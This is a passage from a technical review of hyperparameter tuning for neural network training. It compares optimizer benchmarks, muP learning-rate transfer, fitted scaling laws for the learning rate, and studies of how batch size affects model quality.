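They also give rules of thumb. The most consequential is to use the largest batch the hardware can hold, which they call "a good rule of thumb (without running any experiments)". They reason that hardware often reaches its limit before the critical batch size. This is plausible for a group with a few GPUs, but a lab with thousands can go far past the critical batch size, where a larger batch adds computation to each step and saves little or no time. The rule is also meant to shorten training time and assumes enough steps, so it doesn't apply directly to a fixed token budget. Google's *FAQ* has further examples, such as limiting warmup to 10%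 of the steps and setting the clipping threshold at the 90th percentile of gradient norms. It illustrates why warmup and clipping help but doesn't test those numbers.

Dahl has since co-written *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the open problem of schedules. The study treated the peak learning rate as a nuisance hyperparameter, trying 16 values for each schedule shape. It included more than 10 million training runs on a small image dataset and more than a million with a language model of eight million parameters. The peak rate mattered far more than the type of schedule, except that a constant rate was always worst. Common schedules such as cosine were not optimal, and the best shape depended strongly on weight decay.

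This supports tuning the learning rate first when trials are scarce. But the researchers kept the runs to at most 1,600 steps so that differences between schedules would show up. These differences could be much smaller in long runs.

### Rankings that changed with more tuning

The main evidence for this view comes from comparisons of optimizers, in which different amounts of tuning have produced opposite conclusions. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) begin by arguing that a fully tuned Adam cannot do worse than a fully tuned SGD with momentum, which cannot do worse than plain SGD. Adam divides each step by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, every weight gets nearly the same divisor, and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum at a learning rate of about $\eta/\epsilon$. SGD with momentum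 becomes plain SGD when the momentum is zero.

Two earlier studies had found that Adam did worse. Wilson and colleagues (2017) had tuned only the learning rate and its decay, and Schneider and colleagues (2019) had tuned only the learning rate. Choi and colleagues first reproduced a sample of these results, then widened the search. On an image classifier from the 2017 study, Adam had a higher test error when they tuned only the initial learning rate. Once they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$, all four optimizers reached nearly the same error. On two tasks from the 2019 study, Adam came first, momentum second and plain SGD last when they tuned everything, as the logic implies.

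This is convincing because Choi and colleagues reproduced the old ranking first, which makes the wider search the obvious explanation for the change. They also ran their own comparisons, with 10, 50 or 100 trials depending on the task, and checked that none of the best values lay near the edge of the range searched. The best values of $\epsilon$, which most people never tune, spanned ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. In the most extreme case, NAdam (a close relative of Adam) did best on ResNet-50 with an $\epsilon$ of 9,475, while the usual default for Adam is 0.00000001.

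The study has limits, which its authors acknowledge. They used one batch size per task, and their own rankings also depend on how they tuned. They used earlier trials and long experience to choose the final search ranges, so a newcomer would need more runs than the trial counts suggest. Three of them, Shallue, Nado and Dahl, later co-wrote the Playbook, so the study is not independent evidence for its advice.

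*How much progress have we made in neural network training?*, a 2020 paper, objects that comparisons based on random search may exaggerate the importance of tuning and make optimizers look worse than they are in practice. This is a fair point about how much tuning is needed, since someone who starts from sensible values wastes fewer trials than a random search does. But it doesn't explain the reversals, which came from leaving some hyperparameters at their defaults.

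Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, concluded that the tuning procedure, including the range searched, is part of the method under comparison. Their benchmark, AlgoPerf, sets rules for tuning and measures the time each method takes to reach a target. In its first competition, according to the lecture notes *Benchmarking Optimizers*, a version of AdamW with no outside tuning was about 10% faster than a tuned baseline on the seven tasks that both completed. This result counts against tuning in one's own setting, because it suggests that a well-designed method with good defaults can sometimes beat a tuned one, at least on tasks of that size.

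### New optimizers against a tuned baseline

Wen and colleagues, a separate group at Stanford whose results on the GPT-3 recipe came up earlier, provide similar evidence for language models. They list ten papers on new optimizers, of which eight claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW, one threefold and one 1.4-fold. To see how much of the claimed speedups came from poorly tuned baselines, they compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, at 20 to 160 training tokens per parameter. They swept eight hyperparameters for AdamW and tuned each of the other optimizers separately.

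They measured speedup by comparing how many tokens AdamW and another optimizer need to reach the same loss. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss at different token budgets and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. If the other optimizer used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best, such as Muon and Soap, treat a layer's weights as a matrix and were about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million parameters. Optimizers that handle each weight separately, as AdamW does, averaged less than 1.2 times. The paper that introduced Soap had claimed a speedup of 1.4, the smallest claim on the list and the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. That paper was also one of the few with a separate sweep for the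 baseline.

At 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1, and Muon no longer improved average benchmark scores (67.0, against 67.2 for AdamW). Better tuning of AdamW cannot explain this second drop, because the baseline was already well tuned at the smaller sizes. The drop could be a real effect of scale, or part of it could come from worse tuning of Muon. The settings at 1.2 billion parameters came from formulas fitted to the smaller models, and Wen and colleagues checked only the AdamW formula against a full sweep, so the Muon formula may have been less accurate.

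One of the claims for a new optimizer failed even though the baseline had been tuned. The Sophia team tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best rate for AdamW much lower than with proper shuffling. The sweep therefore found a rate that suited the faulty code. Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 500 million parameters.

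Careful studies can still disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* ranked Muon below two variants of Adam. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to batch size. For the larger experiments, they also point to the learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, because they found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked better in their own sweeps.

These results are consistent with DeepSeek's finding that a wide range of settings gives nearly the best loss, because the differences between good optimizers are small too. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value was enough to eliminate its lead over a rival. An error of that size may be acceptable for a team that just wants a good model, but it can make a comparison of optimizers misleading. Optimizer studies therefore support tuning in research more strongly than they support tuning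 before every training run.

### When the full run can happen only once

The main objection to tuning in one's own setting is that a lab can afford its largest run only once, so it can't try 16 learning rates at full scale. Godbole and colleagues assume the reader can run at least several training jobs in parallel.

When full runs are expensive, they suggest doing many short runs to find good hyperparameters, then a few long runs with the best of them. They think that runs of about 10% of the full length can answer many questions, but warn that the answers may not hold even for runs of 20%.

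The reply holds only if the best values from a short run are still good in a long one, or change in a way the team can predict. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run* ranks hyperparameters by how likely they are to carry over, though it offers the ranking only as a suspicion. Warmup length and initialization (how the weights are set at the start) are very likely to carry over. The optimizer's hyperparameters, which include the learning rate, might do so "loosely", and the learning-rate schedule is unlikely to carry over perfectly. The guide therefore gives the reply only limited support for the learning rate and its schedule.

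Even their safest guess has some evidence against it, since warmup was one of the AdamW settings that Wen and colleagues could not safely fix. Both can be right if a warmup that prevents instability in a short run also prevents it in a long run, but doesn't give the long run its lowest loss.

Frontier labs also have to tune on smaller models, which adds a second assumption. Wen and colleagues tested this directly. For each hyperparameter $h$ that had to change with scale, they fitted

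$$h(N, D) = \alpha N^{-A} D^{-B} + \beta$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $\alpha$, $\beta$, $A$ and $B$ are constants. They estimated these four constants from 12 combinations of model size and token budget, with models of up to 520 million parameters. They then predicted AdamW's settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters and ran a full sweep at that size to check. The predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss, their threshold for keeping a change.

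That is good evidence that tuning on small models can work. But the test model was only 2.3 times the size of the largest model in the fit, and it was trained at 20 tokens per parameter. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, is more than 800 times the size of the test model. A lab that tunes on small models and then trains at that scale is using the fitted formula far outside the range where anyone has checked it against a full sweep.

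## The case for calculating settings from a formula

The third view is that a team should calculate the learning rate for a large run from a formula. The formula adjusts the result of sweeps on small models for the size and length of the planned run.

There are two main methods. Maximal update parametrization (muP) changes the initialization and the learning rate of each layer, so that the best learning rate for a narrow model is also best for a wide one. A fitted law leaves the network unchanged and describes how the best learning rate varies with model size and token budget.

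### How muP works

A network's width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. In an ordinary network, the best learning rate changes with width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which derived muP for Adam, gives the example of a small image classifier whose best rate shifted roughly tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results in the widest.

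This happens because updates add up differently from random initial weights. A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the results. With random weights, positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the sum grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, and giving the initial weights a variance of $1/n$ compensates for that. Training moves all $n$ weights so that their changes push the unit's output in the same direction, and the combined effect grows in proportion to $n$. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step at any width, so a layer twice as wide changes its output about twice as much. Dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width corrects this.

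*Tensor Programs V* also shows the problem in a two-layer linear network, $f(x) = V^\top U x$, with a single number as input and $n$ hidden units. Under the standard rules, the entries of $U$ start with variance 1 and those of $V$ with variance $1/n$. After one step of plain SGD with a learning rate of 1, the output is

$$f(x) = \left[(1+\theta^2)\,V^\top U + \theta\left(\lVert U\rVert^2 + \lVert V\rVert^2\right)\right]x$$

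where $\theta$ here is a single number that depends on the data and the loss, and $\lVert U\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $U$. That sum has $n$ terms and is therefore about $n$, so the output grows with width after a single step. Under muP, $V$ starts with variance $1/n^2$, and its learning rate is multiplied by $1/n$ and that of $U$ by $n$. The two squared terms become $\theta\,n\,\lVert V\rVert^2$ and $\theta\,\lVert U\rVert^2/n$, and both stay close to $\theta$ at any width.

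Those multipliers are for SGD. For transformers trained with Adam, Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, uses the following rules, where $n_0$ is the width of the small model and $\alpha$ the learning rate tuned on it:

| Part of the network | Variance of the initial weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 1 | $\alpha$ |
| Hidden layers | 1 / number of inputs | $\alpha\, n_0/n$ |
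| Output layer | $1/n^2$ | $\alpha\, n_0/n$ |

The standard rules give the output layer's initial weights a variance of $1/n$ and use one learning rate for the whole network. muP leaves the embedding layer's learning rate unchanged because that layer looks up one vector per token and doesn't sum over the width. It starts the output layer with smaller weights because that layer's inputs change in a coordinated way during training, so their effects add up too. Attention scores set how much each token draws on the others. The standard rule divides these scores by the square root of the attention head's size, while muP divides them by the size itself.

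To use muP, a team builds a small model and a large one by these rules, tunes the small one and copies its settings to the large one. Suppose the best learning rate at width 128 is 0.0156. At width 8,192, the embedding layer still trains at 0.0156, and the hidden and output layers train at 0.0156 × 128/8,192, or about 0.00024.

*Tensor Programs V* tuned a 40-million-parameter model, copied the settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and beat OpenAI's published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the main run. But as Lingle points out, *Tensor Programs V* also used higher numerical precision than OpenAI, a different position encoding and a different schedule. The result therefore doesn't show that the copied learning rate was the best for the large model.

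### Lingle's test of muP

Checking that requires sweeping the learning rate on the large model as well. Lingle did so for models with about 2 million, 40 million, 600 million and 10 billion parameters, all with 12 layers and trained on about 190 billion tokens. Of the three values of $\alpha$ Lingle tried, each four times the last, the middle one, 0.0156, was best at every size. The best value for the smallest model was therefore also best for one more than 4,000 times as large.

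In a finer sweep, with learning rates a factor of two apart, the two smaller models still did best at 0.0156, but the two larger ones did best at 0.031. For the 10-billion-parameter model, the copied rate gave a loss of 2.167, 0.28% higher than the 2.161 at the better rate. This gap is close to the 0.25% that DeepSeek accepted as near-optimal, and small enough for noise between seeds to matter.

Lingle found that under the standard rules, by contrast, the best learning rate fell 64-fold as width grew from 128 to 2,048. The best wide model trained under those rules also had a higher loss than its muP counterpart (2.574 against 2.511), although the two models differed in some architectural details as well. This is strong evidence for muP when only width changes.

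Transfer failed in some of Lingle's experiments with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. It failed with trainable scale factors in the normalization layers, and with the standard attention scale unless the small model ran at higher numerical precision. It also failed with AdamW's usual weight decay of 0.1, where the smallest model did best at a quarter of the learning rate that suited the larger ones. Lingle's workaround is to tune the small model without weight decay and add it only to the large one. This removed the drift in the 10-billion-parameter experiment. *Tensor Programs V* had already listed weight decay among the settings that muP doesn't carry over.

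All four models in the large experiment trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment doesn't test whether a learning rate found in a short run suits a long one.

### How to fit a law

A fitted law can include run length from the start. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose several model sizes $N$ and token budgets $D$, all much cheaper than the planned run.
2. For each pair, train at a range of learning rates and find the one with the lowest final loss, often by fitting a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the rate.
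3. Assume a power law, $\eta^* = c\,N^a D^b$. Taking logarithms gives $\log \eta^* = \log c + a \log N + b \log D$, which is linear, so a standard least-squares fit gives $c$, $a$ and $b$.
4. Put the planned $N$ and $D$ into the formula. If possible, first check it against a sweep at a size that was not part of the fit.

DeepSeek LLM (2024) uses a simpler law that predicts the best learning rate from the compute $C$ alone, as about $0.3\,C^{-0.125}$. It therefore gives the same rate to a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly with the same compute.

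Step Law separates model size from run length. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, fitted it to models with 60 million to one billion parameters, trained on 2 to 100 billion tokens. For each model size and token budget they searched a grid of learning rates and batch sizes together, and got

$$\eta^* = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}\,D^{0.307}$$

along with a second formula for the batch size. Here $N$ leaves out the embedding layer. For a model with one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, $N = 10^9$ and $D = 10^{11}$, so

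$$\eta^* = 1.79 \times 10^{-6.417} \times 10^{3.377} = 1.79 \times 10^{-3.04} \approx 0.0016$$

This rate is meant for the batch size that the second formula gives, about 1.1 million tokens.

These laws have to be used with the right units. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (Bjorck and colleagues) gives the optimal learning rate as $0.00155\,N^{-0.23}D^{-0.32}$, with both $N$ and $D$ in billions. Li and colleagues reprint that law with a constant of 0.000013, which gives a rate that is far too low whether $N$ and $D$ are counted individually or in billions.

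*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the learning rate as $38.46\,N^{-0.2219}D^{-0.3509}$ but doesn't state the units of $N$ (model size) and $D$ (training tokens). If both are plain counts, the formula gives 0.000037 for a four-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens. The paper's own table of best rates lists 0.000555 for that model, 15 times as much. The formula's exponent for model size does agree with the table, so it's safer to start from a value in the table and use only the formula's exponents to scale it.

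Here is what the four laws give for one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens:

| Law | Batch size (tokens) | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (Step Law) | 1.1 million | 0.0016 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 1.8 million | 0.0008 |
| Zhou and colleagues (from their table) | 4 million | 0.0008 |
| Bjorck and colleagues | 0.5 million | 0.00036 |

The highest value is more than four times the lowest. The rows are not strictly comparable because their batch sizes and schedules differ. Zhou and colleagues also studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

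Li and colleagues tested several laws at exactly this size, with 120 runs that varied learning rate and batch size. Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09% above the lowest they found. Settings from the DeepSeek law and from the law of Bjorck and colleagues each gave a loss about 0.93% above it. If loss falls with compute to the power −0.05, closing the smaller gap would take about 2% more compute, and closing the larger one about 20% more.

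But the test favours Step Law, because Li and colleagues always lowered the learning rate to 0.00001 by the end of training, whatever the peak. Many teams lower it to a tenth of the peak, so a higher peak also means a higher final rate. When Li and colleagues tried that schedule, the best peak was lower. A law fitted with that schedule may therefore work well with it but do badly in their test. Anyone who takes a learning rate from a fitted law should also use its schedule and batch size.

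### Longer runs and the sign of the exponent

The laws differ most on run length. The best learning rate rises with the number of training tokens in Step Law but falls in the laws from Bjorck et al. and Zhou et al.

Bjorck and colleagues made more than 250 runs, most of them with a fixed batch of half a million tokens. For every model size they tried, from 50 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the best learning rate fell as the run got longer. For the smallest model, it fell from 0.00154 at 25 billion tokens to 0.00021 at 400 billion. They fitted a formula to this model's runs of 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens and used it to predict the best rate for runs of up to 800 billion. The predictions were off by 10 to 15%. Using the best rate from 100 billion tokens unchanged at 800 billion would have given an error of more than 250%.

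Bjorck and colleagues also fitted a law to short runs with the architecture of Meta's Llama 1. Extrapolated to a trillion tokens, the law gave a learning rate of 0.000115 for the seven-billion-parameter model. Meta had used 0.0003, and Bjorck and colleagues concluded that this was more than 2.5 times too high. Their case is weak, because Meta trained Llama 1 with batches of about four million tokens, eight times the standard batch in their study, and they also found that a larger batch raises the best rate. If the best rate grows with the square root of the batch size, as Hugging Face suggests for AdamW, 0.000115 becomes about 0.00033, very close to Meta's rate.

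muP does not remove the effect of run length. *Tensor Programs V* lists training time among the things across which settings carry over, with some caveats. Bjorck and colleagues built their 50-million-parameter model by the muP rules and still found that the best rate fell between 25 and 100 billion tokens. So a team that tunes with muP on short runs needs a separate correction for run length.

The right size for that correction is still uncertain. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, divide the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the number of steps increases. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that this is too strong and uses the cube root, which is close to the exponent of 0.32 from Bjorck and colleagues. For a run ten times as long, the square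 root reduces the learning rate to 32% of its original value, while the cube root reduces it to 46%. Model size may explain part of the difference. Bjorck and colleagues found that the learning rate falls more steeply with run length in their smallest models, and their figures for the 50-million-parameter model imply an exponent of about 0.7.

The positive exponent in Step Law comes at least partly from growth in batch size. The other two groups held the batch size fixed as runs got longer. Li and colleagues chose the best batch size for each token budget, and that batch size grew roughly as $D^{0.57}$. Since larger batches support a higher learning rate, this pushed the best rate up in their longer runs.

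Whether this explains the whole difference depends on how the learning rate should change with batch size. Under the square-root rule, letting the batch grow as $D^{0.57}$ raises the exponent from −0.32 to about −0.03, which is less than half of the way to 0.307. If the learning rate should instead rise in proportion to batch size, the exponent becomes 0.25, which is close to 0.307. The fixed final learning rate could also contribute, but only if it raises the best peak learning rate more in long runs than in short ones. Li and colleagues compared the two schedules at a single run length, so their comparison can't show whether it does.

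The laws roughly agree when model size and run length both grow tenfold. Step Law lowers the learning rate to 39% of its original value, and the law from Bjorck and colleagues lowers it to 28%. They conflict badly for small models trained for a very long time. For SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, Step Law gives a learning rate of about 0.0032 with a batch of 16 million tokens, and Bjorck and colleagues' law gives 0.00006 with a batch of half a million. After a square-root correction for batch size, the two rates still differ ninefold. Hugging Face used 0.0002 with a batch of 2.4 million. That run was more than 50 times as long as any used to fit either law, so neither law's prediction deserves much trust.

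### A fitted law against muP

Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods directly. For the fitted law, they swept the learning rate on mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on about 120 billion tokens. For muP, they tuned the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights on models with 2 billion parameters, then copied these settings to larger models, with corrections for depth, weight decay and run length. They tested each method's settings by training models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

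The fitted law did better at both sizes. After a final decay on a further 100 billion tokens, the four-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% with the fitted law and 42.2% with muP on MMLU, an English multiple-choice knowledge test. On CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

Zhou and colleagues think muP is less necessary for modern architectures. Their models normalize the queries and keys used to compute attention scores, and under the standard rules these scores did not grow out of control as the models got wider. The scores did grow when the researchers left the normalization out of the calculation. They also tuned separate learning rates for four parts of the network and got a loss within 0.01 of the loss with a single rate. They call this difference insignificant, but at a loss of about 2 it is up to 0.5%, twice DeepSeek's tolerance.

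The comparison's scale makes it important, but it doesn't show that muP fails to transfer a learning rate across widths. The four-billion-parameter model was only 1.5 times as wide as the model tuned for it, so the width rule lowered the hidden layers' rate by just a third. The muP runs also differed from the others in initialization, weight decay and the rates of individual layers, and any of these could have caused the lower scores. Zhou and colleagues compared the methods with one run each and did not sweep the learning rate at 500 billion tokens, so we don't know how far either model was from its best rate.

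Supporters of muP can answer only part of this by citing Mlodozeniec and colleagues, whose work appeared a few days before the comparison. Mlodozeniec and colleagues extended muP to cover changes in depth, batch size and run length, as well as the normalization of queries and keys. In their experiments, learning rates carried over across width and depth in these newer architectures too. But Zhou and colleagues had already used the extended rules, including the one for run length, so the muP runs that lost did not use an outdated version.

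One possible defence of the run-length rule is that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested it only with a cosine schedule and warned that it might not be best with others, whereas Zhou and colleagues held the learning rate constant until the final decay. But when a run grows from 200 to 500 billion tokens, the rule lowers the learning rate to 63% of its old value, and the exponent in the fitted law would lower it to 73%. That difference is probably too small to explain the whole gap in scores.

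Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found a clear benefit from tuning each part of the network separately. They tuned learning rates, weight decay, initialization and other settings for 13 types of component in a model with 50 million parameters. With the best shared settings, the model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. When they transferred both sets of settings to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with about 420 times the compute, the ratio fell to 1.32. If the advantage keeps shrinking, little may remain at the sizes that Zhou and colleagues studied, so the two findings need not conflict.

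*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) gives a more direct answer for mixture-of-experts models. It compares a muP model with 5.6 billion parameters to one twice as wide, with 20.7 billion. At each token budget up to 100 billion, the best learning rate was nearly the same for both, and it fell slightly as the budget grew. This supports muP for width at a larger size than in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, though again only for a doubling. It also suggests using muP to convert between widths, together with a fitted exponent to correct for run length.

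### When the power law bends

Using a fitted law means assuming that the best learning rate follows a straight line on logarithmic scales, even far beyond the small runs used to fit it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, using six GPT-2-style models of 22 million to 707 million parameters. They trained the models on 5 to 100 billion tokens, with a fixed batch of about half a million tokens and a weight decay of 0.1. At each model size, they tried learning rates a factor of two apart and estimated the best one from a fitted curve.

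The best learning rate still fell as models and runs grew, but more and more slowly, so the line bent upwards and a law fitted to small runs predicted rates that were too low for large ones. The results of Bjorck and colleagues also show a hint of this. For their smallest model, the best rate at 800 billion tokens was 14% higher than predicted from short runs, although it was lower than predicted at 200 and 400 billion.

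Yang and colleagues explain the bend by the effective learning rate, meaning how far each step turns the weights. In a transformer, normalization layers follow or precede most weight matrices, so multiplying such a matrix by a constant barely changes the output. What matters is the direction of the weights, treated as one long vector $w$. The same step turns a long vector less than a short one. The effective learning rate is the distance between the directions before and after a step, and it is roughly

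$$\eta_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{\eta\, U}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the weight vector and $U$ the size of Adam's update before multiplication by $\eta$. (The effective learning rate of SGD with momentum is a different quantity.)

During training, updates tend to lengthen the weight vector and weight decay shortens it, until the two balance at a length proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$. Substituting that length into the formula makes the effective rate proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, so with a fixed weight decay, halving the effective rate requires cutting $\eta$ to a quarter. Before the two balance, the length still depends mainly on the initial weights, so halving $\eta$ halves the effective rate.

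Reaching the balance takes on the order of $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps. With a weight decay $\lambda$ of 0.1, that is 5,000 steps at a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001 and 50,000 at 0.0001. Long runs do best at low learning rates, so they spend more of their time out of balance. If the best effective rate falls along a straight line on logarithmic scales as runs get longer, the best ordinary rate falls twice as steeply at first and then at the same slope, which produces the upward bend.

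The measurements fit this explanation. The best effective rate stayed much closer to a straight line than the ordinary rate did. Yang and colleagues also trained a 64-million-parameter model with AdamH, a version of Adam that controls the effective rate directly by fixing the length of the weights and the size of the updates. The best rate for AdamH followed an almost perfectly straight line.

To measure the effect of the bend, they predicted the best learning rate for the largest model at 100 billion tokens from its own runs at 5 and 8 billion tokens, which they call a search budget of 13% of the full run. The ordinary law set the rate so low that the model would have needed about 17% more compute to match the loss it reaches at the best rate. Fitting the effective learning rate instead reduced the extra compute to 1.2%.

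| Search budget (share of the full run) | Extra compute, ordinary learning rate | Extra compute, effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| 17% | 13.7% | 1.0% |
| 21% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 55% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The first row is a severe test because it draws a line through two short runs and extends it more than twelvefold. The loss gap behind the 17% is also only 0.0066, which is small enough that it could come from a change of random seed. That gap translates into so much compute because the model had already trained on about 140 tokens per parameter, and the estimate assumes it can catch up only by training for longer. The search budget also counts only one run for each run length, though finding the best rate took nine or ten.

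Extrapolating from smaller models was no safer. At a budget of 21%, it led to 7.9% extra compute with the ordinary learning rate and 2.2% with the effective rate. Yang and colleagues kept weight decay fixed and stopped at 707 million parameters, so nobody yet knows how far the trend departs from a straight line at the size of a frontier model. A team using AdamW also can't set the effective rate directly, so it has to record the length of the weights in its small runs and convert the prediction back into an ordinary learning rate. The effective rate is less necessary with longer test runs, since the two methods differed by only half a percentage point at a budget of 38%.

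## Whether batch size changes the quality of the final model

Many people who train image classifiers believe that small batches give better models, while many who train language models believe that small batches make training unstable and that larger ones are safer. Experiments support each belief, but most of them did not retune the hyperparameters enough for each batch size or gave one batch size more training than the other.

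### Small batches and flat minima

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues gave the best-known argument for small batches in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They trained six networks on handwritten digits, small photographs and speech. For each network, they compared batches of 256 examples with batches of 10% of the training data, which meant thousands of examples. They used Adam, ran every setting five times and trained until the loss stopped falling. The networks fitted the training data almost perfectly with either batch size, but all six were less accurate on test data when trained with large batches, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

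Keskar and colleagues explained this by the shape of the loss around the final weights. Small changes to the weights barely raise the loss at a flat minimum but raise it steeply at a sharp one. The loss surface is slightly different for test data than for training data, so a network at a sharp minimum can do much worse on test data. They argued that noisy gradients from small batches push the weights out of a sharp minimum but leave them in a flat one. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss. One network trained on photographs had a sharpness of about 29 after small-batch training and 707 after large-batch training.

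Results in the paper's appendix weaken the case that sharp minima make large-batch models less accurate. When rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the images were added to the training data, large batches beat small ones on two of four networks and came within about 1.5 points on the others. The large-batch minima were still sharp, so if sharpness had caused the accuracy gap, most of the gap should have remained.

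The comparison also had two flaws, which Shallue and colleagues point out. It used the same learning rate for both batch sizes. Its networks also used batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network by their average and spread over the batch, so changing the batch size changed what the network computed. Shallue and colleagues report that *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) corrected for the second flaw by normalizing over groups of fixed size, raised the learning rate for large batches, and gave every batch size the same number of steps. Large batches of up to 4,096 examples then did at least as well as small ones.

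### The case for batches of 32 or fewer

For *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Masters and Luschi of the chipmaker Graphcore trained image classifiers with batches from 2 to 2,048 examples, trying a wide grid of learning rates at each size. They used plain SGD without momentum, because the best momentum depends on the batch size and would have complicated the comparison. On small photographs, the best results came mostly from batches of 32 or fewer, and often from batches of 2 to 8. On ImageNet, they came from batches of 16 to 64.

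Masters and Luschi explain the advantage of small batches by how up to date the gradients are, without invoking sharp minima. A batch of 64 examples computes all 64 gradients at the same weights. Thirty-two batches of two examples take the same computation but update the weights after every pair, so later gradients are more current. They also found that, once they divided each learning rate by the batch size, large batches trained reliably over a narrower range of rates. With batches of 16 or more, one network without batch normalization failed to learn at any learning rate they tried.

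Every run lasted the same number of epochs, so the run with a batch size of 2 made 1,024 times as many updates as the run with a batch size of 2,048. The experiment shows which batch size works best for a fixed amount of data with plain SGD, but not whether a large-batch model would still be worse after more training or with another optimizer.

### What Shallue and colleagues found

Shallue and colleagues ran the broadest controlled test. They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of dataset, model and optimizer. The datasets ranged from 45,000 images to about 26 billion sentences, and the models from simple image classifiers to transformers. At each batch size, they retuned the optimizer's settings and counted the steps the best run needed to reach a target error on held-out data. They did not retune momentum for one model, where tuning it made no significant difference.

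Every workload showed the same three regimes as the batch grew:

- **Perfect scaling:** doubling the batch halves the number of steps, so the model reaches the target after the same amount of data.
- **Diminishing returns:** doubling the batch saves some steps, but fewer than half, so the model needs more data in total.
- **Maximal data parallelism:** a larger batch saves no steps, and the extra data is wasted.

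Perfect scaling, where doubling the batch size halves the number of training steps, ended at a batch size of 16 for some workloads and 8,192 for others. The largest batch size that still saved any steps ranged from about 512 to 65,536. The model and optimizer seemed to affect these limits more than the dataset did. Momentum made no difference with small batches but extended perfect scaling to larger ones.

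With a fixed amount of data, these regimes imply that quality should stay level as batch size grows through the perfect-scaling regime, then fall. With a fixed number of steps, quality should improve with batch size until larger batches no longer reduce the number of steps needed, then stay level. Shallue and colleagues never found that a larger batch needed more steps to reach the target. On two small image datasets, they trained for up to 25 hours per run, until the error had almost stopped improving, and the differences between batch sizes were small enough that they could be noise.

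On ImageNet, batches above 16,384 could not reach the target within the training budget until the researchers added label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. Label smoothing cut the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no visible effect at small ones. The researchers had already tried a stronger weight penalty and artificial gradient noise without success. So a large batch may need a new form of regularization as well as a new learning rate, and finding one that works can take several attempts.

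### Why earlier papers disagreed

The papers on image classifiers reached different conclusions largely because they tuned different settings and fixed different budgets:

| Study | Changed with batch size | Budget | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keskar and colleagues | Nothing | Until the loss stopped falling | Small batches better |
| *Train longer, generalize better* | Learning rate, by a conversion | Same number of steps | Large batches as good or better |
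| Masters and Luschi | Learning rate, by a sweep | Same amount of data | Small batches better |
| Shallue and colleagues | Learning rate, momentum and decay, by a sweep | Steps to a target error | Larger batches no worse |

Shallue and colleagues checked this explanation on one of the networks from Masters and Luschi. With plain SGD, perfect scaling ended at a batch size of 16, where Masters and Luschi had seen quality start to fall. With Nesterov momentum, it continued to 256. The advice to keep batch sizes at 32 or below therefore applied to plain SGD on that network.

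Tuning and budget don't explain every result, though. In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) trained an image classifier for 9,765 steps at every batch size. They ran a new learning-rate sweep for each batch size, with 15 runs at each rate. They always normalized over groups of 64 images, which avoided the batch-normalization problem.

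| Batch size | Test accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.5% | 0.232 |
| 2,048 | 94.9% | 0.058 |
| 8,192 | 94.6% | 0.017 |
| 16,384 | 92.5% | 0.019 |
| 32,768 | 89.9% | 0.039 |

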